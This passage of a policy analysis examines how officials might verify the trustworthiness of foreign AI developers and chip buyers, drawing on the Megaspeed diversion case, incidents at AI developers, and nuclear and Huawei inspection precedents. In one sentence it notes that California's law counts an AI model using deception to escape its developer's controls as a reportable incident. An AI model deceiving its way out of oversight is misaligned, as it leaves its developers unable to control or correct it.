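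"Insufficient evidence" is weak clearance when the investigators couldn't get the supplier's records. The finding about her statements is one of the more solid facts in the case because it doesn't depend on where the servers went. It concerns the candour of one manager, who left the company in August 2025. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

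Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks without processors. Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, cites an anonymous senior official who said the racks appeared never to have been unpacked. The official also alleged that most of the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed's companies bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet. According to Singapore, servers went to Malaysia. Both accounts could be right about different shipments, but unused racks are also consistent with a data centre that never opened.

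### Seventeen months without a public warning

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the check. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accuses the department of delaying despite warnings from other agencies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) describes a letter in which she wrote that Commerce had suspended its administrative inquiry after the Justice Department asked for the case.

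Prosecutors have reason to want other agencies to hold back, because a public listing warns suspects, who may destroy records or leave the country, and can complicate a later trial. But in this case little was left to keep secret, since American officers had visited the company and questioned its chief executive, and its main supplier had stopped selling to it. Listing also requires far less proof than a conviction.

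The Bureau could also have used a milder measure, its Unverified List, which names companies whose good faith its officers could not confirm. The list doesn't accuse these companies of anything, but suppliers must take extra steps before shipping to them. The departments have not explained why they went so long without using either list. The listing came within two weeks of Megaspeed becoming front-page news, so public pressure is a plausible reason for the timing, though prosecutors may also have found something new or dropped an objection.

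Because of the delay, an official in another country who checked public records on Megaspeed in March 2026 would have found no listing, charge or unfavourable check. By then two governments had been investigating it for more than a year and Nvidia had dropped it as a customer. Businesses that do not follow export cases closely tend to rely on the list itself. DayOne, a data centre operator, cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit after the unit was listed, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

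### The census and the listing

On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed said it had cooperated with the American inspections. It also said it had hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its graphics processors and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The company maintains that its business is lawful and that no verifiable evidence supports the press reports about it.

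Megaspeed could show that it still had its chips if the law firm published the serial number and location of every processor, Nvidia and the server makers confirmed that the list matched their sales, and an outsider checked a random sample in person. But Megaspeed is the law firm's client, and a client can normally decide whether to release its lawyer's findings. A count made now also wouldn't show who used the chips in 2024. Megaspeed doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

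The listing covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Each needs a licence for anything subject to US export rules, and officials will presume against granting one. The Bureau cited a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion, which also covers diversion that hasn't happened. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, the Bureau did not state that anyone had proved a diversion. CNBC and Reuters identified one of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use all legal avenues to protect its reputation.

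The public evidence gives officials good reason to refuse Megaspeed more chips until someone independent has counted the ones it has. The evidence for the separate claim that those chips are in China is mostly the word of unnamed officials. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against the company.

### The 917 servers

Singapore has gone further in a related case. Its police allege that three people ran the Aperia group of companies, which bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025, and falsely told all three suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) reports two separate fraud charges against a man who allegedly told Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out. Police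 also froze a house worth about S$55 million, which they allege one defendant bought partly with about S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

On 13 November 2026 the police charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. According to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026), the police allege that the two companies obtained 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions over ten months, though the charges are unproven. If each server held eight H100s, the total would be around 7,300 chips, nearly ten times the American threshold for serving Chinese companies from one data centre.

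Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors charged the defendants with lying to suppliers. To prove the lie, they need to show that Aperia never meant to keep the servers, but they don't have to trace where the servers went. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that the servers had gone on to Malaysia but that investigators did not know for certain whether they had stayed there (Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*).

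If the allegations are true, three of the world's largest server makers accepted the same false statement for more than a year. A signed promise about the end user is among the most common documents in an export file, and a diverter can sign one as easily as an honest buyer. The promise still has some value because prosecutors can later charge a buyer who lied, in a country whose courts can reach that buyer. A visit to Aperia's premises a month after delivery would have been better evidence, because the person who signed the statement would have had to show the servers.

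### How far the inspectors can reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security conducted 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, an average of about 25 per country. At that rate, officers in a country with 300 data centre operators would need 12 years to visit each one once, even if they didn't also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and many other goods.

The average hides large differences, and the Bureau can send agents from the United States or ask embassy staff to help. Still, when the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, studied chip smuggling in 2025, the Bureau had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. That officer covered Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, four of the five countries that the Bureau singled out for diversion risk in November 2026.

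To detect a gap of a few per cent, inspectors would have to open a sample of dozens of servers, perhaps at several sites, and match their numbers to sales records. This takes longer than a short visit, so if the Bureau did it at every large data centre, it would complete fewer checks than it does now, and its annual total would look worse. Congress could fund more officers, which would cost very little compared with the value of the chips. The Bureau could also concentrate on buyers that have refused a supplier's visit, if suppliers reported them.

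### Three incidents at developers

Officials may worry about theft or carelessness as well as chip diversion. Nearly every large developer will suffer some incident, so the fact that one happened is weak evidence. It is more useful to know how quickly the developer acted, how fully it explained itself, whether it fixed the cause, and whether any outsider confirmed its account.

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz's chief technology officer said that DeepSeek closed the database less than an hour after Wiz alerted it, and that the flaw was so easy to find that others had probably found it too. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published an account of how long the database was open or who had read it.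 The quick repair is good evidence that someone at DeepSeek was attending to security reports that day, but the missing password is evidence of poor basic security at a company whose product had just become one of the most downloaded in the world.

OpenAI's incident was older and took much longer to come out. Early in 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told employees and the board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing it were that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information, and that it believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That belief may well have been right, but the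 FBI would have been better placed to judge who he was. A foreign government considering OpenAI as a supplier in 2023 had no way to know about the breach.

In the third case, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, in February 2026 of using about 24,000 false accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. It said the three companies had used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. It based the attribution on internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies.

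The three developers did not immediately respond to reporters. DeepSeek had answered an earlier, narrower charge in 2025, during peer review of its R1 model at the journal Nature. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its training data from the web would have included some text written by AI.

If Anthropic is right, this is serious evidence about diversion. A company that sets up thousands of false accounts to get a service it is barred from using has shown itself willing to do what a chip smuggler does with front companies. The large differences between the three companies matter, however, because 150,000 exchanges is about 1% of the total and could conceivably be the work of a small team. Anthropic gains if people believe the accusation, since it competes with all three and argues publicly for tighter controls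 on chip sales to China. It has not published the account records that would let others check the accusation. The episode also reflects poorly on Anthropic's own customer screening, which let in about 24,000 accounts that the company now calls fraudulent.

The scores below rate what each company did and disclosed. They don't rate how serious the incident was.

| Conduct | Speed | Completeness | Repair | Outside confirmation |
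|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, exposed database | Good once warned, though an outsider had to find it | Poor: no public account | Good for the database; unknown for the cause | Good: Wiz found the flaw and reported the fix |
| OpenAI, 2023 breach | Poor: the public waited more than a year | Poor: most details came from the press | Unknown for this breach | Weak: unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, false accounts | Mixed: it caught MiniMax in the act, but after millions of exchanges | Fair: figures for each company, no underlying records | Fair: new detection and account checks, by its own account | Weak: unnamed industry partners |
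| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reply to Anthropic | Poor | Poor | Unknown | None |

No developer has a consistently good record, and the two breaches hardly support ranking developers by country. DeepSeek repaired its fault within an hour but gave no explanation. OpenAI told its own staff about its breach, but the public learned of it from a newspaper. An official could reasonably trust either company a little more if it now published a full account, even years late, because outsiders would have something to check.

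### Why the careful company looks worse

Anthropic appears in that table because it looked for false accounts and published what it found. A developer that never looked would have no such row. This is a selection problem, because outsiders see only the incidents that a company noticed and chose to reveal, or that someone else exposed.

Leave aside outside discoveries for a moment. If a company suffers *N* incidents a year, notices a share *d* of them and reports a share *r* of those it notices, the expected number of public incidents is

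*N* × *d* × *r*.

Suppose a careful company has 4 incidents, notices 90% of them and reports 90% of those, so the public learns of about 3.2. A careless company has 10, notices 30% and reports 20% of those, so the public learns of 0.6. An official who counts public incidents would conclude that the careful company is more than five times as bad, although it had fewer than half as many incidents.

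If customers and governments punish every reported incident, managers can most easily improve their company's record by spending less on detection. A government can counter this by treating incidents that companies report more leniently than those it discovers itself. For export violations, the Bureau of Industry and Security reduces penalties for companies that report themselves, and since 2023 it has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. It also gives credit to companies that report others, so Nvidia might have benefited from reporting the boxes.

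Companies would rather report some incidents than others, so reporting is not always a sign of candour. Reporting an attack by a foreign rival makes a company look important and vigilant, while admitting that it left a database open makes it look foolish. Anthropic's accusation fits its policy views, and it might have been slower to publish a mistake of its own that supported no one's policy argument. An official should give a company more credit for a report that embarrasses it.

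### Reporting duties in California and New York

A legal duty to report incidents can raise *r*, the share of noticed incidents that a company reveals, which would make a lack of reports slightly better evidence that nothing happened. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

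California's duty to report safety incidents helps only slightly, because the state defines those incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief who copied the weights and quietly ran them would not trigger the duty under that heading. Loss of control over a model also counts if it injures someone. A model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls can count without any injury. Neither OpenAI's 2023 breach nor DeepSeek's open database would have qualified. Data protection laws might cover the leaked chats, but they exist to protect users and give officials little help in judging whether a company can guard a model.

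The duties also don't directly improve *d*. A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, and a company that fears fines might prefer not to notice. California's whistleblower protections reduce that temptation, because managers can't be sure that an employee who notices will keep quiet.

California's duty applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including developers outside the United States, though only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a small AI laboratory inside a company the size of Alibaba could easily meet it. DeepSeek's V3 was trained with only a few per cent of 10²⁶ operations, and the duty would not apply to a developer whose models were all that size. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk,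 and it requires the provider to report serious incidents if it offers the model in Europe.

California's attorney general can sue a developer in Hangzhou, but collecting a fine is difficult if the developer has no office, customers or bank account in the United States. A developer that wants American chips has more reason to obey the law if the officials who grant licences ask whether it has done so.

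Foreign officials may find it hard to learn whether a particular developer has had incidents. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which probably makes companies more willing to write frank ones. From 2027 the state's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary, but without the companies' names. A French official considering an American developer will therefore learn roughly how many incidents there were, but not whether that developer had any. She can still ask the developer for copies of its reports, and treat a refusal much as Nvidia treated the closed boxes.

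### What a clean record is worth

Most foreign developers have no known violations. How much that should reassure an official depends on how many times someone competent has looked.

Suppose that 10% of data centre operators divert chips, that a visit exposes a diverter half the time, and that officers visit 5% of operators each year. An official picks an operator with a clean record for the past year and doesn't know whether anyone visited. Her estimate of the chance that it diverts chips should fall from 10% to 9.8%. If she learns that officers did visit and found nothing wrong, it should fall to about 5%. If each visit had an independent chance of exposing the fraud, three such visits would bring it to a little over 1%. But a trick that worked on the first visit may well work on the third, so the figure would be higher in practice.

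Past conduct also reveals less about young companies. A six-month-old developer that has never lost a model may not have had one worth stealing, and a new cloud company that has never resold a chip may not have received any yet. Megaspeed was roughly in that position when Nvidia vetted it, and so are thousands of honest start-ups every year. The lack of a record isn't evidence against them, but it leaves the official relying on other evidence, such as who owns the company and whether it will let inspectors choose which boxes to open.

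## What nuclear and telecoms inspections teach

Governments had to decide whether to trust foreign organisations with dangerous technology long before companies exported AI chips. International inspectors have checked civilian nuclear sites since the 1960s, and from 2010 specialists in Britain examined the code in equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British phone networks. Both groups had more access than any official judging an AI developer has today, but they still missed a great deal.

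### How inspectors count plutonium

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them. Each also signs a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. South Korea's agreement, published by the IAEA, gives inspectors the right and the obligation to check all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. The government declares what material it has and where it is kept. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits.

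The accounts work like a shop's stocktake. Over any period, the material unaccounted for is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If inspectors find 512 kg, the missing 8 kg is roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb.

Measurement errors add up in a big plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, 80 kg could go missing without anyone being sure. Chips are easier to count because each one is either in the server or not.

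### Iraq passed its inspections

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a secret uranium enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no reason to enter. In June 1991, when inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from another site, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

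The earlier inspectors checked whether Iraq had diverted the material it declared, and their accounting was correct. But the secret programme relied mostly on material and equipment Iraq hadn't declared. An honest country would have passed the same inspections, so a pass was almost no evidence against a hidden programme. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also planned to extract bomb material from declared, inspected reactor fuel before the inspectors came back.

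The IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement whose model text the agency's board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites and declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as certain research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to enter with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it.

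### An American ally's undeclared experiments

South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts American troops. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, most analysts assumed the country would follow the nuclear rules strictly, because it gained so much from a clean record.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the agency asked to visit a laser laboratory at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and that South Korea refused both times. The Additional Protocol took effect in South Korea in February 2004, and inspectors got into the laboratory the following month. South Korea still didn't let them take samples, and it maintained that the laser enrichment research used no nuclear material.

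On 23 August, in connection with its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea admitted that scientists at the institute had enriched uranium in 2000. They had made only 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10% on average, but some of it had reached 77%. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5%, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. The government said it had learned of the experiments only that June. It also said that the institute's president had authorised them and that about 14 scientists had taken part.

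A second secret came out through sampling. In November 1997, inspectors' samples from a research reactor in Seoul turned up two particles containing plutonium that no declared activity could explain. When the agency asked about them in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any experiment. New samples confirmed the finding in 2003. In March 2004, South Korea admitted that scientists had tried to separate plutonium in 1982. It had reported at the time that the fuel they dissolved was still in the reactor.

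The Additional Protocol therefore deserves only part of the credit. It probably prompted the admission about uranium, since South Korea would otherwise have had to sign a false declaration. The plutonium case began with physical evidence that inspectors had collected more than six years before the protocol took effect. By then, the agency couldn't confirm South Korea's statement that it had made about 154 kg of uranium metal in the 1980s, because the country had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

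The agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, called the failure to report the experiments a "matter of serious concern", but his inspectors found no sign that they had continued. The agency's board shared his concern and ended its discussion in November 2004 (IAEA, 2004). It didn't refer South Korea to the UN Security Council, though it later referred Iran. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that the agency forgave an American ally for conduct much like Iran's. The comparison is a little unfair, because Iran had also been building a full-scale enrichment plant. But governments plainly found it easier to believe South Korea's explanation that a few curious scientists had acted alone.

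That explanation may well be true. If 14 scientists at a state institute could enrich uranium without their government's knowledge, an allied government's assurance about a private AI company is weak evidence unless that government has inspected the company.

### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Its staff looked for weaknesses in the Huawei products that British phone and broadband companies used. Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who numbered 38 by the end of 2018. All of them needed the same security clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could reject anyone through vetting.

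In 2013, Members of Parliament doubted that staff at Huawei's UK security evaluation centre could be independent of Huawei while on its payroll. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the national security adviser, Kim Darroch, concluded that they should remain Huawei employees, because Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have made it hard to show the same code to government employees. He recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and chair a new oversight board, with Huawei as deputy chair. From 2014, the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found no major concerns.

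The centre seems to have been more independent than you would expect with its staff on Huawei's payroll. If they found a flaw serious enough to threaten the whole country, they could withhold the details from Huawei until British operators had protected themselves, as they did in 2019.

Access was a bigger problem. Darroch judged in his review that Huawei's cooperation "appeared exemplary", with software arriving promptly. But a team at Huawei's headquarters was sending the centre only the source code for features that British operators had bought. The centre appears to have received the full code only from 2017. Huawei may have had an innocent reason for leaving out the rest. Still, for about six years the centre couldn't vouch for the whole of any affected product, and a senior official reviewing the arrangement didn't notice.

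### Which code was running?

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and software called a compiler turns it into the binary file that runs on the equipment. A clean review of the source code is worth little if the equipment runs something else. The centre's staff therefore tried to build Huawei's products from the source code themselves and compare the results with the files Huawei had shipped.

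By the time of the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), the centre had matched Huawei's software to its source code for one product, which no British operator had yet installed. The *Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes the difficulty to how Huawei built its software. Some of its compilers could produce different files from the same code, and its build machines were cluttered with remnants of earlier work. The centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, according to the *Annual Report 2020* (2020), but Huawei still treated each match as a special project for Britain.

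The code the staff could read was worrying. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies, but still included code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. The staff also found that programmers had redefined a safe function so that it called an unsafe one, which made the code appear to follow Huawei's security rules while breaking them.

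In all three years the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board pointed out that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement, and asked for evidence from several versions of several products.

None of this settled whether Huawei would help China spy. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that supervised the work, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, cited the 2019 report as proof that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors" (Huawei, 2019). The evidence couldn't support that, because the evaluation centre had not been able to match most of the code it read to the equipment in use. A spy agency also doesn't need a purpose-built back door if the product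 is full of ordinary flaws. But those flaws aren't evidence of spying, since carelessness would produce them too.

The work was still useful. In 2018 the staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, who could repair them or limit the damage. The board thought this knowledge was the main reason it could give any assurance.

### Why Britain banned Huawei anyway

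In guidance first published in January 2020, the NCSC (2020) lists what makes a supplier high-risk. Some criteria concern the company, including its engineering and past behaviour, and others concern its home country, such as whether the state can direct the company and carries out cyberattacks. Huawei did badly on both kinds, but the NCSC thought operators could manage the risk if they kept Huawei's equipment out of the most sensitive parts of their networks and limited it to 35% of the rest of a 5G network.

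In May 2020, the United States tightened its sanctions to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. The NCSC concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips or build them with untested tools, and that the centre might never gain confidence in the results. The centre was also on the US Entity List, as part of Huawei's British subsidiary, so Huawei might no longer be able to send it affected products or designs to examine.

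The UK Government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, published that July, gives this analysis as the reason for banning purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and removing all Huawei equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) describes the decision as giving in to pressure from the United States and many members of the governing Conservative Party.

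Both accounts are probably right. The American sanctions did undermine the inspections, and British ministers couldn't reverse those sanctions. But ministers also ordered the removal of Huawei 5G equipment already in use, which the NCSC was still willing to oversee. They had some technical reason to do so, because a later American sanction might have stopped Huawei from maintaining it. The official explanation included no new evidence of misconduct by Huawei. The American sanctions changed British policy more than anything the inspectors had found in ten years.

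### Crypto AG and the neutral address

Crypto AG began making encryption machines in Switzerland in the 1950s, and governments around the world bought them. In 1970, American and German intelligence agencies secretly became joint owners of the company, which exported machines with weak encryption that the agencies could break. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993.

GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, investigated after Crypto AG's ownership became public in 2020. GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) points out that Switzerland's neutral image helps Swiss companies abroad, which gives foreign spies a reason to hide behind a Swiss firm.

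Switzerland's federal police investigated Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. The Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the company, but told neither the police nor its own political superiors. It later used the company's weak encryption to read other countries' messages, with American consent. SecurityWeek reports that the Swiss government learned of the arrangement only in late 2019. An American export official who asks a foreign developer to list its shareholders is relying on a check that failed even in Crypto AG's own country.

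Buyers who could examine the machines were better protected. The GPDel believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because the authorities could check the machines' security and even influence their design. They could do this because the company developed and built the machines in Switzerland. Foreign buyers had to rely mostly on the company's word and Switzerland's reputation.

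The case also shows that democratic governments can misuse companies in this way, since two democracies ran the operation and a third quietly benefited. A buyer would not have discovered the operation by studying Swiss laws on compelling companies to help the state, because the owners didn't need to compel anyone.

### What carries over to AI developers

The older fields resemble AI in some ways and differ sharply in others.

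| | Nuclear material | Telecoms software | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, with some measurement error | No | Yes, by serial number | No |
| Does a theft leave a gap? | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| What traces does secret use leave? | Particles that can last for decades | Logs the operator controls | Power use and activity records | Logs the holder controls |
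| Can inspectors tell what it is for? | Partly, from how enriched it is | Partly, by reading the source code | Only by checking the jobs it runs | Only by testing the model |

The IAEA's accounting for nuclear material is a reasonable template for tracking chips, but it is almost useless for model weights because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. Nuclear inspectors also have more time to find evidence. They found plutonium in Seoul 15 years after an experiment there, whereas an AI developer that has wiped its servers may leave nothing to find.

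A uranium stockpile's enrichment level also gives some evidence of its purpose, since ordinary power stations don't need uranium enriched to 77%. But an inspector who knows exactly how a developer trained a model that finds software flaws can't tell from the training whether the developer will repair those flaws or exploit them.

An official who checks only the data centres and models a developer has declared could repeat the mistake made at Tuwaitha in Iraq. A chip licence could borrow from the Additional Protocol by requiring the developer to declare models it uses only internally, every building on a data centre site and its outstanding chip orders, and to admit inspectors at a day's notice. These duties wouldn't expose every secret project, but a developer that left out something it had to declare would be making a false statement, which seems to have mattered in South Korea.

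Baker and colleagues, who proposed the six layers of verification, also borrow the nuclear principle that if a country refuses to cooperate with inspectors, others can presume it has broken the rules. South Korea's refusals in 2002 and 2003 fit this principle, since the laboratory had enriched uranium. But this is only one case, and an AI developer has more trade secrets to protect than a state laboratory does.

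Researchers disagree about how far to take the nuclear comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares controls on AI chips to those on the material for nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued the same year that non-proliferation is the wrong framework because AI has uses throughout the economy. Their objection is persuasive against a single agency that tries to govern all of AI, but weaker against inspecting the few foreign companies that want tens of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues argue that verifying how exported chips are used could replace some bans on exports to whole countries, so American companies could sell more while the security aims behind the bans are still met.

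Huawei's centre is the closest precedent for inspecting a single foreign company over many years. A similar laboratory for an AI developer could examine the developer's security, read its training code and check that customers receive the model that testers approved. Its staff would face a harder version of the problem in Banbury, because a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads source code. Even if they confirmed that the deployed model was identical to the tested one, they would still have to rely on tests to find out what it does.

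Such a laboratory would also need protection from other governments' decisions. In July 2020 the NCSC was trying to move the Huawei centre into a separate company that would not be on the Entity List. A government that wants to inspect a developer the United States might sanction should start by putting the laboratory in a separate company and getting any American permissions its inspectors will need.

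## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to share

An official who has to decide about a foreign developer may have a security certificate, a chip count, an auditor's report and a view of the developer's home country. Some of this evidence deserves far more weight than the rest, and some of it may conflict. She can combine it using a standard rule from statistics, then use a rule from medicine to judge whether the result is good enough to justify sharing.

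### Combining the evidence

The official begins by estimating how likely the developer is to be trustworthy before she looks at any evidence about the company itself. She might base this on how similar companies in the same country have behaved. She then converts the estimate into odds. A 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1, and a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. For each piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a trustworthy developer would produce that evidence than an untrustworthy one:

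final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3.

To convert the odds back to a probability, she divides the odds by the odds plus one, so odds of 4 to 1 become 4/5, or 80%. She can also consider the evidence one piece at a time, because the odds after one piece become the starting odds for the next, as *A defense of Columbo* (2010) explains.

You can multiply the ratios this way only if the pieces of evidence are independent once you know whether the developer is trustworthy. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) sets out this condition. For example, untrustworthy developers that pass one test must be no more likely than other untrustworthy developers to pass the next.

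The official should do a separate calculation for each thing she means by "trustworthy", because a chip count with a ratio of 5 for resale may have a ratio of about 1 for theft.

She also has to be careful with other people's conclusions. Suppose a British agency tells her that a developer is 95% likely to be trustworthy. That figure includes the agency's starting estimate, which may rest on the same alliance as hers, so she could count the alliance twice if she treats the figure as new evidence. She should ask what the agency found and judge for herself how often an untrustworthy developer would have produced the same finding.

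### How sure is sure enough

Let *B* be the benefit of sharing if the developer is trustworthy and *L* the loss if it isn't, both compared with refusing. If the probability that it is trustworthy is *p*, the expected gain from sharing is

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the rule to Pauker and Kassirer, who compared the benefit of treating a sick patient with the harm of treating a healthy one.

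If the possible loss equals the possible benefit, the official should share when she is more than 50% confident that the developer is trustworthy. If the loss is 19 times the benefit, she needs 95% confidence, and if it is 99 times the benefit, she needs 99%. The threshold should be higher for weights than for chips because nobody can recall weights once they are shared. *L* would be smaller if the developer could easily get an equivalent elsewhere, such as chips from Huawei, because refusing would then prevent little harm.

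Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the rule fails if the probability and the outcomes overlap. If an official lowered *L* because the developer probably won't divert anything, she would count that probability twice, since *p* already includes it. Djulbegovic and colleagues also let decision-makers give harms extra weight. Two governments could therefore agree on the evidence but reach different decisions without either making an error, perhaps because one has more to fear from a cyberattack.

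The rule applies when the official has to decide now. If she can order another check first, she should ask whether any possible result would change her decision.

### Two invented companies

Every number in this example is invented. A firm from an allied country starts at 90% and a firm from a non-allied country at 50%. Each can obtain a security certificate, undergo a chip census and submit to a deep audit.

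| Evidence (all figures invented) | Trustworthy firms that pass | Untrustworthy firms that pass | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security certificate | 95% | 70% | 1.36 |
| Chip census | 95% | 20% | 4.75 |
| Deep audit | 90% | 30% | 3 |

Passing all three multiplies a firm's odds by about 19.3. The non-allied firm's odds rise from 1:1 to about 19.3:1, and the allied firm's from 9:1 to about 174:1. The next table uses the invented thresholds of 95% for chips and 99% for weights.

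| Firm | Probability that it is trustworthy | Chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-allied, uninspected | 50% | No | No |
| Allied, uninspected | 90% | No | No |
| Non-allied, passed all three | 95.1% | Yes | No |
| Allied, passed all three | 99.4% | Yes | Yes |

The alliance makes the allied firm's starting odds nine times as good, a bigger improvement than the certificate and the census provide together. But it isn't enough on its own to justify either transfer. An official who exempts allies from inspection is either assuming much better odds than 9 to 1 or accepting a bigger risk than she would from anyone else.

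The census provides more than half of the total evidence, measured by adding the logarithms of the ratios, and the certificate provides about a tenth. Yet without the certificate, the non-allied firm would reach only 93.4% and miss the threshold for chips. I wouldn't want a licence to depend on such a weak piece of evidence. When one does, the official should look for stronger evidence.

A failed check can matter more than several passes. In this example, 5% of trustworthy firms and 80% of untrustworthy ones fail the census, so a failure divides the odds that a firm is trustworthy by 16. For the allied firm, the probability would fall from 90% to 36%, and passing the other two checks would raise it only to about 70%. If allied firms are exempt from the census, officials never learn which of them would have failed.

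The example overstates the case for sharing model weights, because it applies one probability to every kind of misconduct. If the official is worried only about theft, the census is almost no help. The same starting estimate and the other two ratios bring the allied firm to 97.3%, which is too low for sharing weights. An attack test with a ratio of 7 would raise that to 99.6%.

### When two checks use the same records

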